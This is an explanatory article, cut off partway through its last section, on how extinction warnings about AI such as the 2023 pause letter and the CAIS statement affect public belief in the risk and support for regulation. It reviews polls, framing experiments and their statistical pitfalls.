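# Experiments on AI extinction messages and public support for regulation

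## Extinction warnings about AI and how their effects are tested

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have studied how the public responds to the warning that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. They ask whether people who hear it worry more, whether they believe anything can be done, and whether they support regulation or take action to promote it. Most of this work concerns existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future. An extinction message is a text, headline or talk that presents AI as a possible cause of either outcome.

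Warnings that AI could cause human extinction are older than today's chatbots. The physicist Stephen Hawking and two AI researchers made a version of this warning in 2014, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025). David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that researchers used to fear that raising the subject would hurt their careers. That changed in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when two public documents brought the idea to a mass audience.

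### The two warnings of 2023

The earlier document was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures. The letter raises several fears, including propaganda, the automation of jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", but does not use the word "extinction".

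Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence about extinction: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Krueger says that he initiated it. Roose (2023) reported in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release. They included Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By contrast, the pause letter had attracted few signatures from the leading laboratories.

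Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, told Roose that the statement was deliberately short, because a long list of proposed interventions would have diluted the message and a single short sentence could unite experts who disagreed about remedies. The sentence names a danger and a level of priority but no policy, so a person can agree with it while opposing every particular law. Pollsters and researchers have since reused it word for word as a survey question.

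Critics of the pause letter and the CAIS statement argued that talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms, meaning damage AI already does or is close to doing, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the pause letter cited, described ignoring active harms as "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made the same objection to the CAIS statement in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. CAIS had asked for attention to both kinds of risk in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), but Lennard (2026) was still making the objection in September 2026, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real,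 Existing Harms of AI*, amid new warnings from researchers and executives.

Another worry is that extinction warnings frighten people into giving up, since someone who expects extinction and sees no remedy has little reason to write to a representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that reminders of death make people defensive, so most will dismiss a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

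### What the studies measure

Both worries are claims about how a message affects its audience, which can mean at least eight different things. The questions in the table are examples.

| Outcome | Typical measure |
|---|---|
| Perceived likelihood | "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction within ten years?" |
| Perceived severity | "How serious would the consequences be if it happened?" |
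| Worry | "How worried are you about this?" |
| Perceived efficacy | "Would regulation reduce the danger?" or "Would your own action help to bring regulation about?" |
| Support for a policy | "Should the government license the most powerful AI systems?" |
| Salience | The place AI takes when people rank the problems they think important |
| Intention to act | "Would you sign a petition on this?" |
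| Action | Whether the person signs when the petition is on the screen |

The perceived likelihood and severity of AI risks can vary independently. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Their first study asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. They later decided that this question combined likelihood with impact, so they asked about the two separately in the studies that followed. In the third study, respondents rated existential risks well below immediate ones for likelihood but about level with them for impact, a difference that a single question about "risk" would not have shown.

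Support for a policy is also distinct from a sense of danger. The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has one seven-point item on whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society and another on whether AI requires regulation. A respondent can see AI as an opportunity and still strongly favor regulating it, as many people presumably do with aviation or medicines.

AI does worst on salience. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in polls they cite, around 60% of the public say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and much research finds broad support for strong rules. They argue that this gap matters because elites and institutions mostly decide policy on low-salience issues. A message could therefore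 add several points to support for regulation without putting any pressure on legislators.

The last gap is between opinion and mobilisation, or getting people to act. Hoes and Gilardi treated supporting a petition on responsible AI development and signing a petition as separate outcomes. Saying yes to a survey question takes no effort, and people overestimate how much they will do later.

### Polls, before-and-after tests and experiments

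A poll measures how many people hold a view at one moment, so it cannot show how a message affected them. If people who have heard of the CAIS statement support regulation more than people who have not, the statement may have persuaded them, or they may be people who follow the news and would favour regulation anyway.

Trends over time have a similar weakness. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter, the CAIS statement and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, Britain, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until press reports of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. They conclude that the warnings did not mobilise the public. The data show no surge after the warnings, but nobody can observe the same years without them, and search data would miss a slow change in opinion among people who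 never looked the subject up.

A before-and-after test comes closer to measuring a message's effect by asking people the same question before and after they receive it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports such a test at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, where Soares was the speaker. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The study had no control group, which would have received no message or an unrelated one for comparison. The surveys were an hour apart, so outside news is unlikely to explain the rise, but answering a question once may change how people answer it again. Also, 40 people who filled in the first survey did not fill in the second. If people who were unconvinced were more likely to skip it,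 the average rise would look larger than it was.

Random assignment deals with most of this. Researchers let chance decide who sees the message, so the groups differ at the start only by luck, in ways that statistics can quantify. Other influences on the answers, such as the day's headlines or fatigue with the questionnaire, affect every group alike. A later difference between the groups is therefore good evidence that the message caused it.

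Random assignment is different from random sampling, which determines who enters a study. Hoes and Gilardi recruited their 10,800 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. They assigned these people to groups at random, so the comparison between groups is sound, but the wider public might react more or less strongly.

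Most experiments on extinction messages are framing experiments, in which researchers show randomly chosen groups different presentations of one subject, each stressing a different aspect, and then compare the groups' answers. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group five headlines with short lead texts about AI as an existential threat, a second group five about immediate harms, and a third group five about benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent. The control group saw no headlines, so a difference between it and the existential threat group might come from the extinction content or simply from having just read five items about AI. Comparing the headline groups with one another helps distinguish these explanations.

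Political scientists have used framing experiments for decades. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled the results of earlier ones on politics. As its title suggests, one short text is likely to produce a real but limited change.

### Preregistration and the size of an effect

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and measured 19 outcomes over their three studies. In preregistration, researchers file their hypotheses and planned analyses, with a date, before they collect the data, which limits the temptation to report only what worked. Hoes and Gilardi's article concentrates on three of the 19 outcomes, but readers can check the public plans to see what else they set out to test. Preregistration doesn't prevent chance findings, however. At the usual significance threshold, a test of an effect that doesn't exist gives a false positive one time in twenty, so 69 tests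 of a message with no effect would produce three or four false positives on average.

In a hypothetical experiment, 500 participants read an extinction message and another 500, the control group, read nothing. All 1,000 then rate their support for a new AI regulator from 1 to 7. The control group averages 5.0 and the message group 5.3, so the effect is 0.3 points. To compare this effect with results on other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual answers spread. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the standardised effect size is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, which is small by a common rule of thumb.

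A different sample of 1,000 people would give a slightly different estimate. The standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is 1.5 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.095. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 0.11 to 0.49. About 95 in 100 intervals built this way contain the true effect. This one excludes zero, but it includes effects from about a tenth of a point to nearly half a point, a wide range for anyone deciding whether to pay for a campaign. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the message had no effect, is about 0.0016.

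Now suppose the team asked twenty questions. If the message changed nothing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The effect on support for the regulator remains significant, with a corrected p-value of about 0.03. A rise of 0.2 points in willingness to contact a representative, with the same spread of answers, has a p-value of 0.035 alone but 0.70 after correction, so the team could not claim that the message had this effect.

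In the second study by Hoes and Gilardi, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of AI's immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, the direction the distraction hypothesis predicts. The raw p-value rounds to 0.00, but the corrected one is 0.051, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. It would be a mistake to treat 0.051 as no effect and 0.049 as a discovery, and *Effect sizes in political science* makes much the same point about values of .06 and .04. Repeating the test is more informative, and the drop did not recur in the third study.

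Finding no significant drop in concern about present harms does not show that extinction messages leave that concern intact. *Effect sizes in political science* mentions a proposal by Rainey (2014) to use 90% confidence intervals when arguing that an effect is negligible. If worry about job loss fell by 0.05 points in the invented experiment, the 90% interval for the change would run from −0.21 to 0.11. Researchers who had decided beforehand that any drop of less than 0.25 points was trivial could then call the effect negligible. With 100 participants, the interval would be about three times as wide, and they could conclude very little.

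### Demand effects and ceiling effects

Participants often guess what a study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want. This is called a demand effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that it could affect their own test, because people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI threatens humanity may feel social pressure to report a higher risk when asked the same questions again. Anonymous polling reduced that pressure but did not remove it. Random assignment does not remove it either, because only the group that reads the message gets a hint about what the researchers want. Researchers can bury the key question among unrelated ones, wait some days before asking it, or record an act that takes some effort, which fewer people will do just to please them.

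Ceiling effects hide change. At the Harvard talk, 93% of the 89 people already agreed with the CAIS statement when they arrived, so agreement could rise by seven points at most. It rose by three, to 96%. The share who agreed *strongly* had more room to grow and went from 73% to 85%. Someone who saw only the figures for overall agreement would have concluded that the talk barely changed people's priorities. Support for regulating AI often starts high as well, so a small rise may reflect the starting point more than the weakness of the message.

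## Polls on extinction risk and regulation, and what question wording does to them

Most Americans supported regulating AI before the pause letter and the CAIS statement appeared. In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, 82% of the 2,050 adults in a Harris-MITRE poll favoured government regulation. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked a more specific question, whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices. 55% were in favour and 41% against.

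Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, cite both results and compare them with their own poll, which they ran in April 2023 for Rethink Priorities, a non-profit think tank. They asked 2,444 adults a question very close to Monmouth's and adjusted the answers to represent the US adult population. They estimated that 70% were in favour and 21% against, which is 15 points more support than in Monmouth's poll. Opinion may have moved in the three months between the polls, when GPT-4 and the pause letter were released, but the samples also differed.

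### Support for a pause, and how much people worried

Elsey and Moss estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose it, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure. The polling company YouGov had recently asked a similar question in three wordings and found 58% to 61% in support and 19% to 23% opposed. One of YouGov's versions mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the pause letter. Elsey and Moss wrote only that "some" had signed, to reduce demand effects, and added a short account of what other technology leaders thought.

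The added counterargument probably doesn't explain the whole gap. One of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition and still drew 60% support. Respondents weren't randomly assigned to one pollster's wording or the other's, so differences between the samples could account for some of the nine points. In every version, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one.

The two pollsters' descriptions of AI may have mattered more. When Elsey and Moss asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. In the Monmouth poll, only 9% expected more good, while 41% expected more harm and 46% expected equal amounts of each. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile machines to mind. Elsey and Moss also offered a wider range of answers, and they could not tell which difference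 explained the gap in results.

Respondents supported these measures without worrying much about AI. In the same April poll, 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. YouGov had reported that 46% of people were somewhat or very concerned that AI might end the human race, but "concerned" can refer to likelihood, severity or worry. To measure active worry separately, Elsey and Moss asked how much people worried in their daily lives and asked about likelihood in another question.

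### How many people expect AI to cause extinction

Questions about likelihood gave an even wider spread of answers. YouGov changed its approach between two polls. In the later one, it asked how likely AI was to end humanity, listed AI alongside eight other possible causes, and asked a follow-up question about concern only if respondents had not called the outcome impossible. YouGov wanted to avoid forcing respondents to accept that AI could end humanity, or prejudicing them by asking about the pause first. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes two other approaches: asking for a numerical probability, and asking people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. The table compares these early US results.

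| What respondents judged | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of extinction from AI within 10 years | 9% "moderately likely" or more | Elsey and Moss |
| Likelihood within 50 years | 22% "moderately likely" or more | Elsey and Moss |
| Likelihood with no time limit (YouGov) | 17% "very likely", 27% "somewhat likely" | Elsey and Moss |
| Probability by 2100 | Median about 15%, most common answer about 1% | Rethink Priorities |
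| Single most likely cause of extinction | 4% AI, 42% nuclear war | Elsey and Moss |
| Up to three most likely causes (YouGov) | 17% AI, 55% nuclear war, 38% climate change | Rethink Priorities |

Much of the spread comes from the time frame in the question. A person who thinks AI might destroy humanity in 300 years can answer "somewhat likely" to YouGov's question and "not at all likely" to the ten-year one. The number of choices matters too, since a larger share of people named AI when they could name three causes than when they had to name one. When asked for a probability, respondents most often said about 1%, yet half gave roughly 15% or more. Someone could accurately cite these results to show either that hardly anyone saw AI as the main threat to humanity or that the typical American thought the danger considerable.

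Elsey and Moss also checked whether respondents were misreporting their views, either playing down a belief in extinction for fear of seeming unhinged or exaggerating it for fear of seeming naive. They asked people to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that people describe others more candidly than themselves. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% gave that answer for themselves. Some people may have understated their own belief, but they may also have just overestimated everyone else's.

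### Agreement with the CAIS statement, and reasons for disagreeing

The CAIS statement names no date or probability, and it drew more agreement than most questions about likelihood. In a Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. A July 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a US research and polling group, found 70% agreement. Both agreement figures are much higher than the 22% who thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years. These results are compatible, because even a small chance of extinction could justify making it a priority.

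For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed, somewhat over 300 people. The researchers sorted that group's explanations into themes, and an explanation could fall under more than one.

The most common reason for disagreeing, given in 36% of the answers, was that other problems mattered more. This reason was more common among younger people who disagreed (43.3%) than among older ones (27.8%). Many respondents objected that the statement puts AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others named climate change, which the statement does not mention. In another 23.4% of answers, respondents denied that AI would cause extinction, though some of them wanted controls on AI for other reasons. In 21.6%, respondents said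 AI was not a threat yet. Smaller groups wrote that humans would always control AI (8.8%), that AI had benefits (8.8%), that it was incapable of such harm (5.0%) or that the fear came from science fiction (2.9%).

Objections to the comparison make the 26% or 31% who disagreed hard to interpret, since someone who rejects placing AI beside nuclear war may still want a regulator. Rethink Priorities notes that people can read "alongside" in at least three ways: that the risks are equally important, that they are roughly the same kind, or only that AI belongs somewhere on the list. The comparison could provoke a backlash, but it could also stop readers from assuming that the statement is about something milder, such as job loss. Explanations written after the fact cannot settle this. Testing it would require showing randomly chosen groups the statement with and without its second half.

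The "not yet" answers are the most likely to be out of date. Respondents wrote them in 2023, and one complained that Siri could not reliably take dictation. Many respondents treated AI's weakness at the time as reason enough not to make it a priority, without saying why preparation could wait. A message aimed at these people would need to explain why rules have to be in place before the danger arrives, which is different from persuading them that AI could kill everyone.

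### Wording tests and polls in 2026

By 2026, pollsters were asking about specific rules as well as regulation in general. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June through opt-in online panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for federal tests of the strongest models on national-security grounds to 78% for mandatory safety standards when the only other choice was no regulation.

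Three of the survey's questions made voters choose between two approaches, and they show how much an answer depends on the alternative offered. The ban would have stopped companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
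| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for a ban is 63% in one row and 21% in another. These answers are consistent, since anyone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would pick the majority option every time. But a campaign group that published only the last row could claim that most voters want to stop the development of more powerful AI, and an industry group that published only the middle row could claim that they reject the idea. The institute found a smaller shift on local data centres, where 57% chose a ban over a data centre with no AI-specific rules and 38% chose the identically worded ban over one with safeguards.

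Some changes in format made little difference. A formal review process before release had 65% support when voters were asked whether they supported or opposed it, and 68% when they chose between a review like that for new drugs and a lighter touch. The broad finding that a majority wants binding oversight therefore holds up well. The exact percentage is less reliable, partly because the questions contained warnings. The description of mandatory standards mentioned preventing AI from being used to make bioweapons or from evading human control, so voters in effect read a very short message about catastrophic risk before they answered. The institute also named costs such as slower innovation, but nobody knows how the same people would have answered without the warnings or the costs.

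The survey's highest figures come from statements that voters could only accept or reject. Of those voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that loss of control is a serious risk which Congress should address, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. These figures probably overstate support, because people tend to agree with survey statements whatever their content. The second statement also joins two claims, so a voter who thinks Congress should deal with AI but considers the risk modest cannot say both.

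Other polls from autumn 2026 had similar results. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. AP-NORC reported in October that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and stated the result in the title of its article, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*.

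The 27-point gap between YouGov's 46% in 2023 and Quinnipiac's later 73% is not a reliable measure of how much fear of extinction has risen, because the two companies sampled different people and worded their questions differently. Quinnipiac's "threaten human survival" is a weaker phrase than YouGov's "end the human race". Some rise is likely, since the newer polls consistently lean negative, but measuring it would require asking comparable samples the same question repeatedly.

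Most of this evidence is American. GovAI's January 2025 review of opinion research, *What does the public think about AI?*, describes public sentiment as mixed but leaning somewhat towards concern. It cautions against applying its findings to other parts of the world.

### Why strong support can go with low salience

Survey respondents can support any number of rules. Ranking problems is harder because moving AI up means moving something else down. The people who told Rethink Priorities that climate change or nuclear war mattered more made that trade-off without being asked to, after reading a statement that only mentioned other risks. AI ranks lower when a pollster requires everyone to make the trade-off.

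In a 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland ranked AI below war and unemployment as a concern. But when they were asked about particular effects of AI, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, who analysed the survey. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

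They explain the combination by arguing that most people see AI as one of several forces that make life less secure, rather than as a separate problem, so their concern about AI shows up under unemployment or mental health when they rank issues. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) emphasises the same personal effects, such as weaker relationships. The idea is plausible, but a ranking alone cannot confirm it, because someone who ranks unemployment first may be thinking about AI or about interest rates.

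A Swedish follow-up by Futurion and Seismic in 2026 came closer to testing the connection by asking how AI would change each problem over the next five years. Swedes saw war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as the biggest problems in society, and they expected AI to make both worse (Futurion, 2026). They were most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment. Healthcare was one of the few areas where they expected AI to help. People can connect AI with the problems they rank highest, at least when they are asked about the connection directly.

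The importance people give AI also depends on the period a question covers. *AI becomes a top global concern*, by Zhang and Johnson, reports a 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm. Just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. In a survey of US voters, AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues, though it had risen more than any other issue in a year, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*. The samples and lists differ, so the results can't be compared directly, but part of the difference may be that many people see AI as a future problem, as did the respondents who told Rethink Priorities that it was not a threat yet.

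AI's low ranking therefore looks more likely to change than it did in 2025. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. Still, a legislator would have many more urgent concerns than an issue ranked 29th, however large the majority for safety standards.

### Did concern about loss of control halve?

Two accounts of the Seismic survey disagree about the trend in concern. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the foundation found that concern about AI loss of control "halved in two years", from 67% to 36%. The post treats this as a sign that talk of extinction is failing. But Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern has held steady at around 60% in various polls, citing the same survey as an example.

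The survey's design counts against the claim that concern collapsed over two years. Seismic ran the survey only once, in June 2025, so the earlier figure must have come from another poll with its own question and sample. The post does not give the question wording for either percentage or say who answered. The 67% might be the share who were concerned at all, and the 36% the share who put loss of control among their main worries.

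Trippenbach and colleagues also had good reason to report a fall in concern if they had found one. Two of the four authors, including Trippenbach, work for Seismic, and a halving of concern would have been the best evidence for the paper's argument that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public.

Other polls don't show a collapse either. In Germany in June 2023, about 70% of people agreed somewhat or strongly that they feared AI would become uncontrollable. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 US adults, reported by Futurism, 67% believed that AI would have consequences beyond our control. A year later, the AI Policy Institute's poll, which used the generous wording described above, found 84%.

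The halving should therefore be disregarded. The claim of stability has the same problem to a lesser degree. Trippenbach and colleagues support it by comparing a 2023 British government survey with Seismic's own 2025 survey of five countries, but similar percentages from different populations do not establish a trend. The surveys suggest that around 60% or more of people express concern when asked directly about losing control of AI, but they do not establish whether that share rose or fell between 2023 and 2025.

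### Do people who see more risk want more regulation?

Campaigners who use extinction messages usually assume that people who come to see AI as more dangerous will want stricter rules. Several surveys show that the two views are correlated. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed the answers of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. They averaged three questions on slowing AI development into one score, and three on banning certain technologies, such as AI smarter than humans, into another. They then used regression to compare how each score varied with perceived risk, trust and demographic characteristics, holding the other factors constant in each case.

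Perceived risk had the strongest association with support for both slowing AI and bans. A person who rated the risk one standard deviation higher (about 1.6 points on a seven-point scale) scored 0.49 standard deviations (about 0.8 points) higher on support for slowing AI and 0.59 standard deviations (about one point) higher on support for bans. Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 28% to 46% for slowing AI, and from 20% to 46% for bans.

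People who trusted the government to regulate AI were somewhat more supportive of both a slowdown and bans, and people who trusted AI systems were less supportive of both. Trust in AI companies was associated with lower support for a slowdown, but it had no significant association with support for bans once the model included perceived risk.

Bullock and colleagues' measure of perceived risk does not isolate extinction. It combines agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. Respondents agreed least with the extinction statement, which averaged 3.86 out of 7, just below the midpoint, compared with 5.07 for harm to future generations. Someone who worried about jobs and surveillance but thought extinction absurd could still score high on the index.

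A more recent and much larger survey found the same association outside the United States. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, as did people who were older, better educated, better off or more knowledgeable about AI. Political ideology and trust in government made no significant difference. Bullock and colleagues got a different result on trust, perhaps because their questions were different. Agreeing that AI "requires regulation" takes less trust in government than agreeing that the government should slow AI down or ban parts of it.

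In an experiment within the survey, Lundgren and Tallberg also showed people pairs of invented regulatory proposals with randomly varied features and asked which they preferred. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, about four times the difference made by who would regulate or at what level. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky. But the experiment only measured beliefs about risk and did not randomise them, so it cannot show that making the public more afraid of AI would increase the demand for safety, even though it shows that a focus on safety makes a proposal more popular.

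A German study suggests that fear may have more effect on how strict people want the rules to be than on whether they want any. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people, which is the source of the 70% above. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link answers that help to predict one another, with a table of probabilities for each link. A computer searched for the arrows that best fitted the data, within limits the researchers set. They then calculated how much each answer contributed to the variation in another.

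Fear that AI would become uncontrollable accounted for 87.7% of the variation in views about whether the planned EU regulation was too strict or not strict enough, but only 0.4% of the variation in whether people wanted legal requirements for AI at all. The underlying probabilities differ less than the 87.7% figure may suggest. Among people who strongly agreed that they feared uncontrollable AI, 48% called the EU rules not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed.

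The second number largely reflects a ceiling effect. About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements, and the question allowed only yes or no, so there was little variation for any factor to explain. Even among people who found the EU rules too strict, 73% wanted some legal requirements. Where support is already this high, a campaigner has little to gain from raising it further, and would do better to measure whether a message changes how strict people want the law to be.

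### Why the correlations do not show that fear raises support

All of these surveys measured beliefs about risk and support for policy at the same time, so the link between them could arise in several ways. Belief in the risk might lead people to support regulation. People who already dislike technology companies, or new technology in general, might be more likely both to rate the risk as high and to support regulation. Or people who already support a ban might rate the danger higher to justify it. Bullock and colleagues controlled for trust in AI companies and for demographics, which addresses some of these possibilities, but they could not control for attitudes the survey did not measure. They acknowledge that their data could not test causation and that asking about everything in one questionnaire may inflate the association.

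In the German survey, 92% of people who had recently seen or heard something about AI in the media wanted legal requirements, compared with 82% of those who had not. The coverage may have persuaded some people to support regulation, or people who follow the news may have favoured it anyway.

Many people evidently want restrictions on AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In the poll by Elsey and Moss, the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause, yet belief that AI might cause extinction fell with age. Women supported a pause more than men did, although they were less likely to think that AI would become more intelligent than people. Across the whole sample, people who expected extinction within 50 years were more likely to support a pause, but that belief was not robustly associated with support for an FDA-style regulator.

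If the whole association found by Bullock and colleagues were causal, a message that raised perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations would raise support for slowing AI by 0.49 × 0.2, or about 0.1 standard deviations. That is roughly 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and an experiment with 500 people in each group would usually fail to detect it. The real effect would be smaller if other attitudes explain part of the association. It could be negative if the message also convinced readers that regulation would not work.

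## How far articles, arguments and talks change belief in extinction risk

Several studies have presented people with arguments that AI poses an extinction risk and measured how much their estimates of that risk changed. The average increase ranged from about one to eleven percentage points across studies. Because the studies used such different methods, the message that produced the largest increase isn't necessarily the most persuasive.

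### News articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants the public to know more about these risks, ran its first tests in December 2022. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants recruited through Prolific. Each survey questioned participants before and after they saw a single article or video, with no control group. The items included a Vox article that made the case for extinction risk in 500 words, a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning, and two articles from the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

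Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and the Observatory counted a person's awareness as raised if AI moved up the list or appeared on it for the first time. Awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, and in 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. Participants also estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

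The list is a weaker measure than the average probability. Before the message, more than 90% of participants named neither AI nor robots. Someone who has just watched a video about AI will think of AI more readily when asked to list dangers, even if the video did not persuade them. The scoring also counted only rises. It put participants who moved AI down the list in the same "no effect" category as those who changed nothing, so a group that answered at random would still seem to contain people whose awareness had increased. The average probability counts falls as well as rises, so they offset each other.

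Afterwards, participants tended to see institutions as important in dealing with the threat, and those whose awareness had risen widely supported a government role in regulating AI. The share who supported military involvement in AI development did not grow. The support for regulation is weak evidence that the messages had an effect, since most Americans already favoured it. The participants were also unrepresentative. According to a comment on the Existential Risk Observatory's summary, Prolific's users are quite liberal and educated, and 74% of them voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

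In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test on 350 Americans, 50 for each of seven items, and added a question asking them to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Rise in average probability of extinction | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|
| *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN video with Stuart Russell | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC video with Gary Marcus | 9 points | 1.3 |
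| *Economist* item | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| *Time* article by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 4 points | 0.9 |

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade more. Over 80% of participants expressed some trust in the *Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox groups. The results for concern fit this explanation, but those for probability don't, since the Fox video did as well as the *Economist*. The content also differed between outlets, so its effect can't be separated from that of the outlet. Showing the same article under different outlets' names would separate them.

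Groups of 50 are too small to rank seven items reliably. On the list measure, awareness rose in 52% of the *Economist* group and around 30% of the Fox groups. The 95% confidence interval for that 22-point difference is about 3 to 41 points, and adjusting for the selection of the best and worst of seven results would widen it.

The share of participants who named AI before seeing any item rose from 6.9% in the December 2022 round to 12.3% in the April 2023 round. The Observatory reports this as growth of 178%, but the correct figure is 78%. The Observatory suggests that publicity around ChatGPT may be the reason, which is plausible, though the two rounds questioned different people.

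### Eleven arguments, including one about music

Katja Grace and Nathan Young found a much smaller shift in 2024 when they showed Americans short written arguments. They ran four polls with about 570 participants in total, 500 of them in the main one. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, they described the work as "small and scrappy".

Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. In the main poll, 65% gave the same estimate both times, 20% raised theirs and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

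Roughly 100 people became more worried and 75 became less worried, which is weak evidence of any effect. If the two directions were equally likely, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Under the Observatory's scoring rule, the same poll would have shown that arguments raised awareness in a fifth of the public, and the result would not have counted the people who became less worried.

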